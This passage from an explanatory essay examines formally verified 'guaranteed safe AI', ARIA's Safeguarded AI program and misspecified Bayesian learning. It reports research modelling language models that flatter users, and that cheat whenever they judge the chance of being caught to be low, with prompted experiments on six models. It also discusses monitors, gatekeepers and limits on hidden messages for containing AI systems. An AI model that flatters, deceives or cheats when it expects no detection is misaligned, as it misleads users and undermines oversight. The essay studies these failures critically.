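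### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels from each scale.

| Part | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
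| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated search for inputs that cause failures, guided by the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

If experts had audited the three assumptions, the tank's world model and specification would be at Level 3. Its verifier would be at Level 10. The posterior over theories that Bengio wants to learn with neural networks would be a Level 2 world model, or Level 4 if it passed further checks. His guardrail is therefore one way to implement the framework, and it still leaves open whether the true theory is in the hypothesis class.

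Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at Level 8 or above. At Level 8, the developers at least know how much of the space of possibilities they have not covered. But a high level for one part can't make up for a low level in another, so even a flawless proof about a black-box simulator is no more trustworthy than the simulator.

### The objection that the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its stated properties. He likes formal verification and attended the workshop where the framework's paper was drafted, but he declined to co-author it. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time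 on threat modeling, listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or would not be a problem.

He also points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is a good objection to proving things about a network's weights, but it doesn't apply to the tank's gate, because nobody has to analyze the network.

The main objection applies to the tank. The defenders answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. An inspector can compare the gauge with a better one, and a regulator can dispute the figure of 0.5 bar. This is an advantage over assumptions hidden in training data. However, people might audit the three assumptions without ever thinking of the people downwind. Testing is better in this respect, since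 a real tank on a test site obeys all the laws of physics, including those nobody thought to write down.

### Biology, society and missing data

Andrew Dickson argues that the required models cannot be built, because proofs need a complete set of rules and no one could write one down for biology or society. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not make the landing software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

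Dickson says that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with perfect rules, the simulation would need data about the body's starting state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of one human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation may be harder to model. A chatbot's answer could end up in a private email or a political speech, so the modelers wouldn't know whose minds to include.

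These examples count most against the boldest version of the proposal. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) called provable compliance with human requirements the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. But a proof about DNA synthesis need not involve a simulated body. Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark meant a machine that can make only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. Engineers would then have to prove that the machine can make only those sequences, and the board would be responsible for the biology.

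As Hatfield-Dodds says, this moves the problem, but the move is useful because a board can leave off any sequence it doesn't understand, though this would hinder researchers who need new ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more ambitious AI system that verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below a set bound. Dickson's objection is much stronger against that idea, because the system would need a model of how molecules cause disease.

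### Conservative models

Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, replied that a model only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for much that couldn't. It doesn't have to be complete or precise. For example, the tank's model can't predict the pressure a second from now, but the proof requires only an upper limit. Modelers can likewise allow for any human behavior within some broad set instead of predicting what each person will do.

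Allowing for more uncertainty can make the tank less useful. The gate's threshold is 10 bar, minus the possible gauge error and the largest rise that pumping could cause. If the engineers are unsure about pumping and allow for a rise of 2 bar, the threshold falls from 9.3 to 7.8. If they allow for a rise of 10 bar, the guarantee still holds, but the tank is useless because the gate never permits pumping. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find models of realistic systems that are both sound and useful.

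Ammann suggests that we could guarantee a virus can't infect humans by checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it is harmless. Each check would involve only a tiny patch of cell membrane, so the test is far more manageable than simulating a body, though Ammann says it is too hard for current technology. It would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test is sound only if the list of ways into a cell is complete, and it wouldn't cover a sequence that someone inserts directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which is one of Dickson's examples.

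A reader commenting on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that conservatism doesn't help much because the hard part is predicting the world at all. For instance, a verifier can approve useful code and block attacks only if its world model can distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw. If the model can't, a conservative verifier has to block both.

### Watching for a wrong model

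The defenders accept that the world model may sometimes be wrong, so they want a *runtime monitor* that compares what happens with what the model allows, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. He is right if "guarantee" means an unconditional promise about the world. But a certificate holds only on the condition that the world model is right, and a monitor can check whether that condition is still met.

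How much this helps depends on how fast the failure develops. Suppose the tank is at 9.6 bar when the vent sticks, and the pressure rises by 0.3 bar per second. Two gauge readings can differ by up to 0.4 bar through gauge error alone, so the monitor should raise the alarm only when a reading is more than 0.4 bar above the one taken when venting began. Gauge error can also hide a rise of up to 0.4 bar, so the alarm is certain only once the pressure has risen by more than 0.8 bar. That takes about 2.7 seconds, but the pressure passes 10 bar after about 1.3 seconds.

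Engineers could lower the gate's threshold to leave time for the alarm, but they would need to know how fast the pressure can rise when the vent sticks, and they would need a backup that doesn't depend on that vent. The monitor therefore also needs a model, one that describes failures.

Shorter promises are easier to keep. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier checks only that the backup could still return the system to safety from wherever the next two steps might lead. If it could not, the backup takes over immediately. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the model accumulates. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof about $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least

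$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million per second, the tank's guarantee holds for a day with probability at least about 92%. For a year, the formula gives a lower bound of practically zero. Somebody also has to justify the one-in-a-million figure, because the proof cannot.

### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is about whether, for a given hazard, it is easier to justify a model of the hazard or a claim about how the AI system behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues offer chess as a reason for optimism, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. They accept that the answer may differ between domains and that only experience will settle it.

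For the tank, the model's three testable assumptions are much easier to defend than any claim about what a neural network will do. But for a chatbot that gives personal advice, the model would have to cover human psychology and much of society. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that an accurate model of human behavior would be an artificial general intelligence, so anyone who could vouch for it would already know how to vouch for a very powerful AI system.

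Once they discuss particular domains, the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest.

| Domain | Defenders | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A good place to start | Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson both favor verification here |
| Self-driving cars | Proofs for modeled situations, plus monitors and backups | Dickson expects proofs about approximate models to save lives, but no guarantee against crashes |
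| DNA synthesis | Feasible with approved lists or very cautious rules | Far beyond current science if a proof has to establish that a sequence is harmless |
| Chatbots | Ammann considers the framework a poor fit | No guarantee in prospect |

Their disagreement about cars is mostly over whether to call the result a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds's more serious complaint is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the framework is feasible, but about general AI when arguing that it is necessary.

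Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing power grids and other infrastructure would limit what a hostile AI system could do. She says the framework is also meant for AI that can manipulate people. Such a system would receive a formally stated problem and return a solution with a proof, without ever talking to anyone. If the proof also showed that no other solution exists, the system could only give that answer or withhold it, which leaves almost no room for hidden messages. This seems a sound way to contain a system that solves formal problems, but it does not make the same system safe to use as an adviser or a negotiator, and companies will want to sell it for both uses.

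### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple initially directed. ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine research teams were working on the applications part of the program in April 2025.

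ARIA has since dropped much of the original plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had canceled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for the program, because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team into software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

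It then canceled the second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. In the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity.

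So far the program has mainly produced foundations. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on mathematical languages for writing sound overapproximations of many kinds of systems, and several of these projects have already closed. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and modeled how it works. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI tools, which is a much earlier stage than running a supply chain under a certificate.

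The newest funding, £22 million for eight projects, is for proofs about real software and hardware. The targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the teams will work in eight-week sprints so that ARIA can keep adjusting its goals to what AI can do.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to difficulty in modeling the physical world. But the program has moved toward the domain where its critics already accepted formal proof. It ends in late 2027. Unless Ammann opens another round of applications before then, the program may do little to settle the argument about physical systems.

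The verifier has improved quickly. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI's success rate on one kind of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs well before it helped much with models and specifications.

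Ammann also writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the *trusted base* (everything a proof relies on without proving it) comes to consist mostly of the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people find gaps in both, for example by generating surprising cases that a specification allows.

The difficulty exists even in software. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that specifications never capture exactly what people want from a program. Modern programs also depend on other organizations' systems, whose code the verifier can't see, so a proof has to rest on simplified assumptions about them. Ammann's thesis also lists as an open problem how a customer or regulator can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them, a question Dickson had raised about physical machines.

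## What a coherent learner does when no hypothesis is true

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the class with one another, so an agent whose hypotheses are all false will usually still become nearly certain of one of them. Engineers who write a safety certificate can plan for a wrong world model by adding a monitor and a backup, but Bayes' rule includes no such safeguard.

### Can the truth be in the class?

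An agent can't work out what a hypothesis predicts if doing so takes more computation than the agent has. The world contains the agent and much else, so the agent can't model it exactly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem *irreflexivity*. It affects any agent that has to model itself, such as one that rewrites its own code. It also affects agents that model each other, because two agents can't both do so perfectly. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda led to one of the remedies discussed below, criticizes Bayesian agents for having "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

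Making the hypothesis class enormous, as Bengio suggests, does not fully solve this problem. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world with AIXI in it falls outside the class. A real machine that approximates AIXI can use only the hypotheses it has the resources to evaluate.

A reader of the same post objects that learning a rule doesn't always require computing it. Suppose somebody labels networks of dots and lines using one of two rules. The first gives the size of the largest group of dots that are all connected to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group in which no two are connected. Both numbers are infeasible to compute for large networks. But a learner who may choose the network can identify the rule by asking about one in which every dot is connected to every other, since the label will be the total number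 of dots under the first rule and 1 under the second. The reply is that such cases are contrived. Nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe.

The reply seems right about the universe, though not about every task. A simulated bandit with 1,024 possible reward rules is realizable because its designers made it so. For a system that acts in the open world, it is safer to assume that every hypothesis is false and ask how much damage this does. (Having the truth in the class is no cure-all either. In simulations by Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, a perfectly rational decision-maker with one mistaken prior sometimes did worse with a sound prediction model's help than without it.)

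### The closest hypothesis

If no hypothesis is true, the winner is usually the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For a true distribution $P$ and a hypothesis $Q$, the KL divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when $Q$ matches $P$ exactly, and large when $Q$ gives low probability to things that happen often. When observations are independent, each one shifts the log odds between two hypotheses by the difference in their divergences, on average. Even a small difference therefore adds up, and the odds eventually favor the hypothesis with the smaller divergence overwhelmingly.

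Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth in this sense. If there are several, the agent's beliefs need not settle on any one of them. For example, the agent choosing between a 60% and a 40% coin swings between them forever when the coin is fair, because both hypotheses are equally far from the truth.

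The closest hypothesis is the best one for predicting the data, if we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, but it isn't necessarily the best one to act on. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a simple example. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, 90% heads and 40% heads. Before each flip, the agent can bet a dollar at even odds on either side, or stay out.

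The divergences are 0.311 for the 90% hypothesis and 0.081 for the 40% hypothesis, so after a few hundred flips the agent is nearly certain that the coin favors tails. It bets on tails every time, expecting to gain 20 cents per bet, but loses 20 cents on average. If it had believed the 90% hypothesis, which is further from the truth, it would have bet on heads and gained 20 cents on average. The 90% hypothesis predicts badly because it gives tails a probability of only 10%, but the bet depends only on which side is more likely.

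The same thing can happen with a safety-relevant belief, and the error that causes it can be about something irrelevant. Let the robot survey bridges and record whether each one is weak and whether it is raining. In truth 5% of bridges are weak and it rains half the time. The robot has two theories:

- Theory A is right about the rain but says that only 0.5% of bridges are weak.
- Theory B is right about the bridges but says that it rains 80% of the time.

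Theory A has a divergence of 0.071 and theory B has one of 0.223, so after 1,000 surveys the odds typically favor theory A by around $10^{66}$ to 1. The robot then crosses untested bridges, valuing each at +0.495 when it is really worth −4.05. By then it has seen about 50 weak bridges, which are evidence against theory A, but the weather is much stronger evidence against theory B. A prior that included a theory with both numbers right would have prevented this. Including such a theory is easy when only two numbers have to be right, but hard when the theory has to model the world.

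### A coin that alternates

A coin always alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and initially considers every value of that chance equally likely. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, its probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession.

The agent becomes certain that the chance of heads is 0.5, which is correct as a statement about frequencies. After 1,000 flips, a 60% chance of heads has only $0.96^{500}$ times the likelihood of a 50% chance, or about one 700-millionth.

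Now somebody who has noticed the pattern offers the agent a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails, but offers it only when the next flip will be tails. The agent calculates

$$0.5 \times 1.10 - 0.5 \times 1 = +0.05$$

and accepts. It loses a dollar. It accepts the next offer too, and the one after that, and after 100 bets it has lost $100 where it expected to gain about $5.

The agent is coherent throughout. It has not fallen for a Dutch book in the strict sense, because its bets would have made money on many of the sequences it considers possible. Making it lose this way requires an opponent who knows more than it does.

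The agent observes its losses. If the coin were fair, the chance of losing 100 such bets in a row would be about one in $10^{30}$. But under every hypothesis in the class, the flips are independent of one another and of the offers, so no hypothesis explains the losing streak and Bayes' rule cannot shift probability to one that does. If the agent had given strict alternation a prior of one in a million, 40 flips would have made the odds more than a million to one in favor of alternation.

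Pessimism inside the class doesn't help either. A guardrail could use the most alarming theory in its credible set, but the set would soon contain only theories close to 0.5, so the guardrail would put the chance of losing at about 50% when it is 100%.

Some patterns prevent the agent from learning even the frequency. If the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent starts each new run assigning a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in it. Berk's theorem doesn't cover either coin, since it assumes independent observations. An agent in the world normally faces the harder case, in which the truth is outside the class and the observations also depend on one another. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) addresses this case.

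### When Bayesian regression overfits

Bayesian inference can fail to find the best hypothesis in a slightly wrong class, although statisticians often assume it will succeed. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014; revised version published 2017) gives a simple example.

They generated points on a graph by tossing a fair coin for each one. On heads, they chose $x$ at random between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, they put the point exactly at (0, 0). In one version the hypotheses were polynomials of degree up to 50, all of which assume that the noise is equally strong at every $x$. That assumption is false, because the points at (0, 0) have no noise.

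The best hypothesis is the flat line $y = 0$. It has the smallest KL divergence and makes the best predictions, and the prior gave substantial weight to the simplest model, which contains it. Yet with 100 points the Bayesian curve wiggled visibly. As Grünwald and van Ommen added data in experiments of this kind, the posterior moved to more and more complex models. The points at (0, 0) caused the problem, even though they lie exactly on the best line. Without them, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well.

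This happens because a Bayesian predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, which can represent patterns that no single hypothesis can. No single polynomial in the class can express noise that vanishes at one point, but a mixture of wiggly curves can imitate it if they all pass close to that point and spread out elsewhere. The mixture therefore predicts better than the flat line by the logarithmic score, so Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the wiggly curves. As a result, estimates of the average value of $y$ get worse.

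This doesn't contradict the theorems, which come with conditions. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the posterior concentrates near the closest distribution and shows how fast, but Grünwald and van Ommen point out that such results need much stronger conditions than their counterparts for a correct model. They also write that whether the same thing happens with real data needs further study. In a related setup with a single large model, Bayesian inference did eventually find the flat line, but it needed far more data than it would have if the model were correct.

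Their repair is to slow down the learning. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the *learning rate*:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(h)\,P(e \mid h)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent learns nothing. Statisticians call the resulting posterior *tempered*. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses $\eta$ by checking how well the posterior has predicted the data so far. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, which removed most of the wiggles. Treating $\eta$ as one more unknown and learning it by Bayes' rule did not work, because the criterion that favored the wiggly mixture also favors a learning rate that is too high.

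### When actions shape the data

So far the agent has had no influence on what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to agents whose actions affect what they observe. Economists had long studied people who act on a wrong model, such as taxpayers who confuse their average tax rate with their marginal rate, but mostly one case at a time.

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's behavior is optimal given its belief, and its belief is limited to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, measured on the data that this behavior produces. The behavior and a wrong belief can therefore sustain each other. If one of the hypotheses is true and the data single out one distribution, a Berk-Nash equilibrium reduces to an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian agent's behavior settles down, it settles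 on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

One of their examples comes from a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback plus noise. This belief leaves out regression to the mean, because an unusually bad performance is usually followed by a better one regardless of the feedback.

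Since the instructor mostly criticizes bad performances, criticism seems to work and praise seems to do harm. Suppose the penalty for insincere feedback is twice the performance's distance from average, measured in standard deviations. In equilibrium, the instructor then criticizes about 81% of performances, including many above-average ones. The instructor believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43, and more data will only confirm these estimates.

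This trap is in one respect worse than the dogmatic robot's. The robot kept its habit because it never tried anything else, but the instructor constantly tries both praise and criticism and sees all the results. To discover that the choice makes no difference, the instructor would have to give praise and criticism at random, regardless of how the student did.

Behavior may also never settle. The hypothesis that best fits the data from one action can imply that a different action is better, and the data from that action then favor another hypothesis. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) describes how the agent's posterior in such cases stays close to the hypotheses that best fit the data from the mix of actions it has taken so far, and moves as that mix changes.

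### Language models as misspecified learners

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. They argue that a rational agent with a misspecified model would show sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception, and that this is why developers have trouble training these behaviors away.

In the paper's model of sycophancy, the AI either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, and then receives approval or disapproval. Agreeing earns approval with probability $p_S$ and correcting earns it with probability $p_H$. The AI assumes a simpler model with one unknown number $\theta$, in which agreeing earns approval with probability $\theta$ and correcting earns it with probability $1-\theta$, so it can't represent a user who usually approves of both.

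We can find the best-fitting $\theta$ by counting. Each approved agreement and each disapproved correction multiplies the likelihood by $\theta$, and every other result multiplies it by $1-\theta$. After $n$ interactions, $k$ of them of the first type, the likelihood is $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, which is highest at $\theta = k/n$. If the AI agrees a fraction $\pi$ of the time, this approaches

$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

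and the AI prefers to agree when $\theta^*$ is above 1/2. What it believes therefore depends on what it has been doing. The numbers here are invented to show the four cases:

| Approval for agreeing, $p_S$ | Approval for correcting, $p_H$ | $\theta^*$ if it always agrees | $\theta^*$ if it always corrects | Long-run behavior | With a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Corrects | Corrects |
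| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Either one can persist | Corrects |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Switches back and forth | Corrects |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Agrees | Agrees |

An agent with a correct model is honest whenever honesty earns more approval than flattery. The misspecified agent is sure to be honest only if honesty earns approval more than half the time and flattery earns it less than half the time. In the second row, honesty earns more approval than flattery, but that is not enough to ensure that the misspecified agent is honest.

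Xu and colleagues call an action *rationalizable* if it belongs to a set of actions that are each a best choice under some belief that fits the data those actions produce. The definition covers cycles of actions as well as stable habits. They propose calling an AI system safe if no unsafe action is rationalizable, and present this as stricter than the definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, under which a system could pass verification against a false world model. But working out which actions are rationalizable requires knowing the true approval rates, or more generally the true process that generates the data, and designers who knew that would already have a correct world model to verify against.

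Their model of deception has a different built-in flaw. The AI can only entertain beliefs about its chance of being caught that fall within some interval. It can be honest for a reward of 10, or cheat and get 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught, so cheating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 45%. If the whole interval is below 45%, the AI cheats forever, however often it is caught. If the whole interval is above 45%, it never cheats, even if nobody is watching.

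Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models from four developers, all released in 2024 or 2025: two of Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat. The model chose to agree with the user or correct them, then received a random score of 0 or 1 with the set probabilities. The researchers prompted the model to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" and showed it its ten latest choices and scores. They tested a grid of 100 combinations of probabilities, with ten runs of 50 steps for each.

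The results matched the table. The models reliably corrected the user only when correcting earned a reward more than half the time and agreeing earned one less than half the time. When both often earned rewards, some runs ended in steady agreement and others did not. When both rarely earned rewards, the models switched most often.

However, much simpler learners would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent keeps a separate estimate for each action, so its model is correct, but starts both estimates at one half, remembers only ten steps and always picks the action with the higher estimate. It sticks with whichever action it tried first when both give high rewards, and keeps switching between them when both give low rewards. The experiment doesn't distinguish this agent, which explores too little, from one that confuses agreement with honesty.

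A better test would put both actions in the history. The model would see eight agreements, 70% of which earned approval, and two corrections, which nearly always earn approval. An agent with the one-number model should keep agreeing, since $\theta^*$ is about 0.58, while an agent with a separate estimate for each action should switch to correcting.

The deception experiment is weaker still as evidence about how models learn, because Xu and colleagues set the models' beliefs by prompt. They told the overconfident agent that it puts the risk of being caught below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". Models with this prompt cheated nearly every time, even when they were always caught, and models with the opposite prompt almost never cheated. This shows that the models follow instructions about what to believe. In a third prompt, they told the models to estimate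 the risk from the observed frequency but keep it between 10% and 60%, which is the formula in the theorem. With this prompt, the models cheated less as the risk rose, but without the sharp change at 45% that we would expect from an agent calculating expected utility.

Both experiments also assume that a model reading a history in its prompt performs something like a Bayesian update. Xu and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work for this but don't test it. Their theorems are sound for agents that fit the description and are a useful warning about reward schemes, but they give little reason to think that language models fit it.

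Their proposed remedy is for developers to shape an AI's hypothesis class so that it can't believe that cheating is safe, for instance with a risk-assessing module that never reports a risk below some floor. But when the real risk is below that floor, the AI stays honest because it overestimates the risk. It would be no use as the honest predictor Bengio wants, and somebody would have to find in advance every belief that could make a harmful action look good.

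### Arbitrarily small errors

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that nearly correct hypotheses can fail to produce nearly correct beliefs. Cohen and colleagues relied on something like the opposite assumption when they suggested that a good approximation to the truth might be enough for their guarantee.

Berk's theorem doesn't distinguish between hypotheses that fit equally well. In Jin's running example, a worker's career isn't advancing, and two explanations fit perfectly. Either the worker has no ability, in which case circumstances don't matter, or the worker has some ability and circumstances exactly cancel it out. On a graph of ability against circumstances, the first explanation is a line and the second is a point.

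Jin proves that the posterior favors the explanation with more nearby values that fit the data almost as well. A line usually has more of these than a point, but if the fit worsens slowly enough away from the point, the posterior favors the point instead. This happens in one version of the example, where the worker correctly takes all the data into account and ends up blaming circumstances.

Jin then adds a tiny misspecification. One of the worker's signals has an average of $\tau$, slightly above zero, but the worker's model allows only averages of zero or less. The same two explanations fit best, but the fit now worsens faster around the point, and the worker ends up blaming a lack of ability. This happens for every $\tau$ above zero, however small, but at exactly zero the belief returns to what it was before.

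The jump occurs in the limit of infinite data, which the learner approaches slowly. In one case of the example, with $\tau$ at zero, the odds in favor of blaming circumstances grow as the twelfth root of the number of observations, so a million observations multiply them by only about three. A rough calculation suggests that an error of size $\tau$ starts to matter only after about $1/\tau^2$ observations, which is a million for an error of 0.001. Both explanations also predict the same data, so the change would hardly affect a system that only forecasts the worker's career. It matters for an agent that has to decide whether to try a different job, because the two explanations have different implications for that choice. Jin notes that in neural networks, too, many different settings of the weights produce the same predictions.

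### What the remedies cost

Tempering is the remedy with the smallest downside. Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes did hardly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was correct, and much better when it wasn't. But tempering doesn't change which hypothesis fits best. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with a learning rate of 0.4, the odds in favor of the wrong hypothesis grow 40% as fast, but the agent still ends up betting on tails. Tempering helps when the class contains a hypothesis that is good to act on but the posterior fails to settle on it.

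Lanzani leaves the updating alone and changes how the agent chooses. For each hypothesis $q$, the agent imagines an adversary who can replace it with any other distribution $p$, but pays a penalty for moving far away. The agent values an action at

$$V(a) = \sum_q P(q \mid e)\,\min_p\left[E_p[U(a)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,D(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

and takes the action with the highest $V$. When $\lambda$ is near zero, moving is so expensive that the rule is almost the same as maximizing expected utility. When $\lambda$ is large, the agent prepares for nearly the worst. The new idea is to let the data set $\lambda$. The agent measures how much worse, per observation, its best hypothesis explains the past than the best distribution from a much wider set, and divides this shortfall by a constant $c$.

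With the 60% coin, the shortfall approaches 0.081. The agent stops betting on tails once $\lambda$ exceeds $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405, which happens if $c$ is below 0.2. If the truth had been in the class, the shortfall would have gone to zero and the agent would have come to behave like an ordinary Bayesian. Lanzani proves that, with a suitable $c$, such an agent does about as well as it could guarantee itself even when misspecified, and close to the best possible when its class is nearly right. Ordinary expected-utility maximization lacks the first guarantee, and permanent worst-case thinking lacks the second.

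The proof assumes that the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes many problems where actions shape the data. No single value of $c$ works for every problem. The agent can also alternate between caution and boldness. When it acts cautiously, its hypotheses explain the results well, so it becomes bolder. The bolder action then produces surprising results, and it becomes cautious again. Lanzani uses this pattern to explain cycles in monetary policy, but it would be undesirable in a system that controls a power grid.

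The rule can also detect a misfit only if some model in the wider set captures it. If the set contains only coins with a fixed bias, the agent facing the alternating coin detects no misfit, because 0.5 is already the best bias, and it keeps losing. If the set allows a different chance of heads for flips the agent bets on, as Lanzani's does, the misfit is easy to detect, because all those flips were tails.

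In *infra-Bayesianism*, the framework that grew out of Kosoy's research agenda, each hypothesis is a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The agent judges an action by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore be definite about one part of the world and leave the rest open.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a betting game that uses two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask, and the player wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of answer doesn't affect the truth, so the bet looks favorable and he plays. But whenever he would get one of the questions wrong, Omega asks him that one. He has only a 1 in 4 chance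 of being right about both, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that leaves open how Omega chooses, in the form of a set of probability distributions. Whatever answers she might give, she would lose on average under at least one of these distributions, so she declines to play.

An agent like Ingrid would also refuse the bets on the alternating coin if its hypothesis didn't specify when the offers would come. The table compares average winnings per bet offered. In the last column, the coin really is fair and the offers come at random.

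| Way of choosing | 60% coin, even odds | Alternating coin, offers only before tails | Fair coin, random offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | −$0.20 | −$1.00 | +$0.05 |
| Tempered posterior | −$0.20 | −$1.00 | +$0.05 |
| Lanzani's rule | $0 if $c$ is below 0.2 | Depends on the wider set | +$0.05 in the long run |
| Infra-Bayesian with wide sets | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The infra-Bayesian agent never wins or loses because it can't tell an honest offer from a rigged one and turns both down. Narrower sets of environments would let it accept the honest offers, but the designers would then need a reason to rule out the rigged ones. Infra-Bayesianism still makes a realizability assumption, that the real environment belongs to at least one of the sets. This is much easier to satisfy than requiring the hypothesis class to contain an exact description of the world. But as with the pressure tank,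 a set wide enough to be certain of containing the real environment may leave the agent unwilling to do anything.

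## Whether uncertainty about the objective protects against a wrong one

An agent can be wrong about what people want even if it is right about how the world works, and data about the world will not correct that error. The robot that valued a collapse at −1 estimated the risk perfectly and crossed anyway. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that designers leave the robot uncertain about its objective. It would start with a prior over what people might want and update it based on what they say and do.

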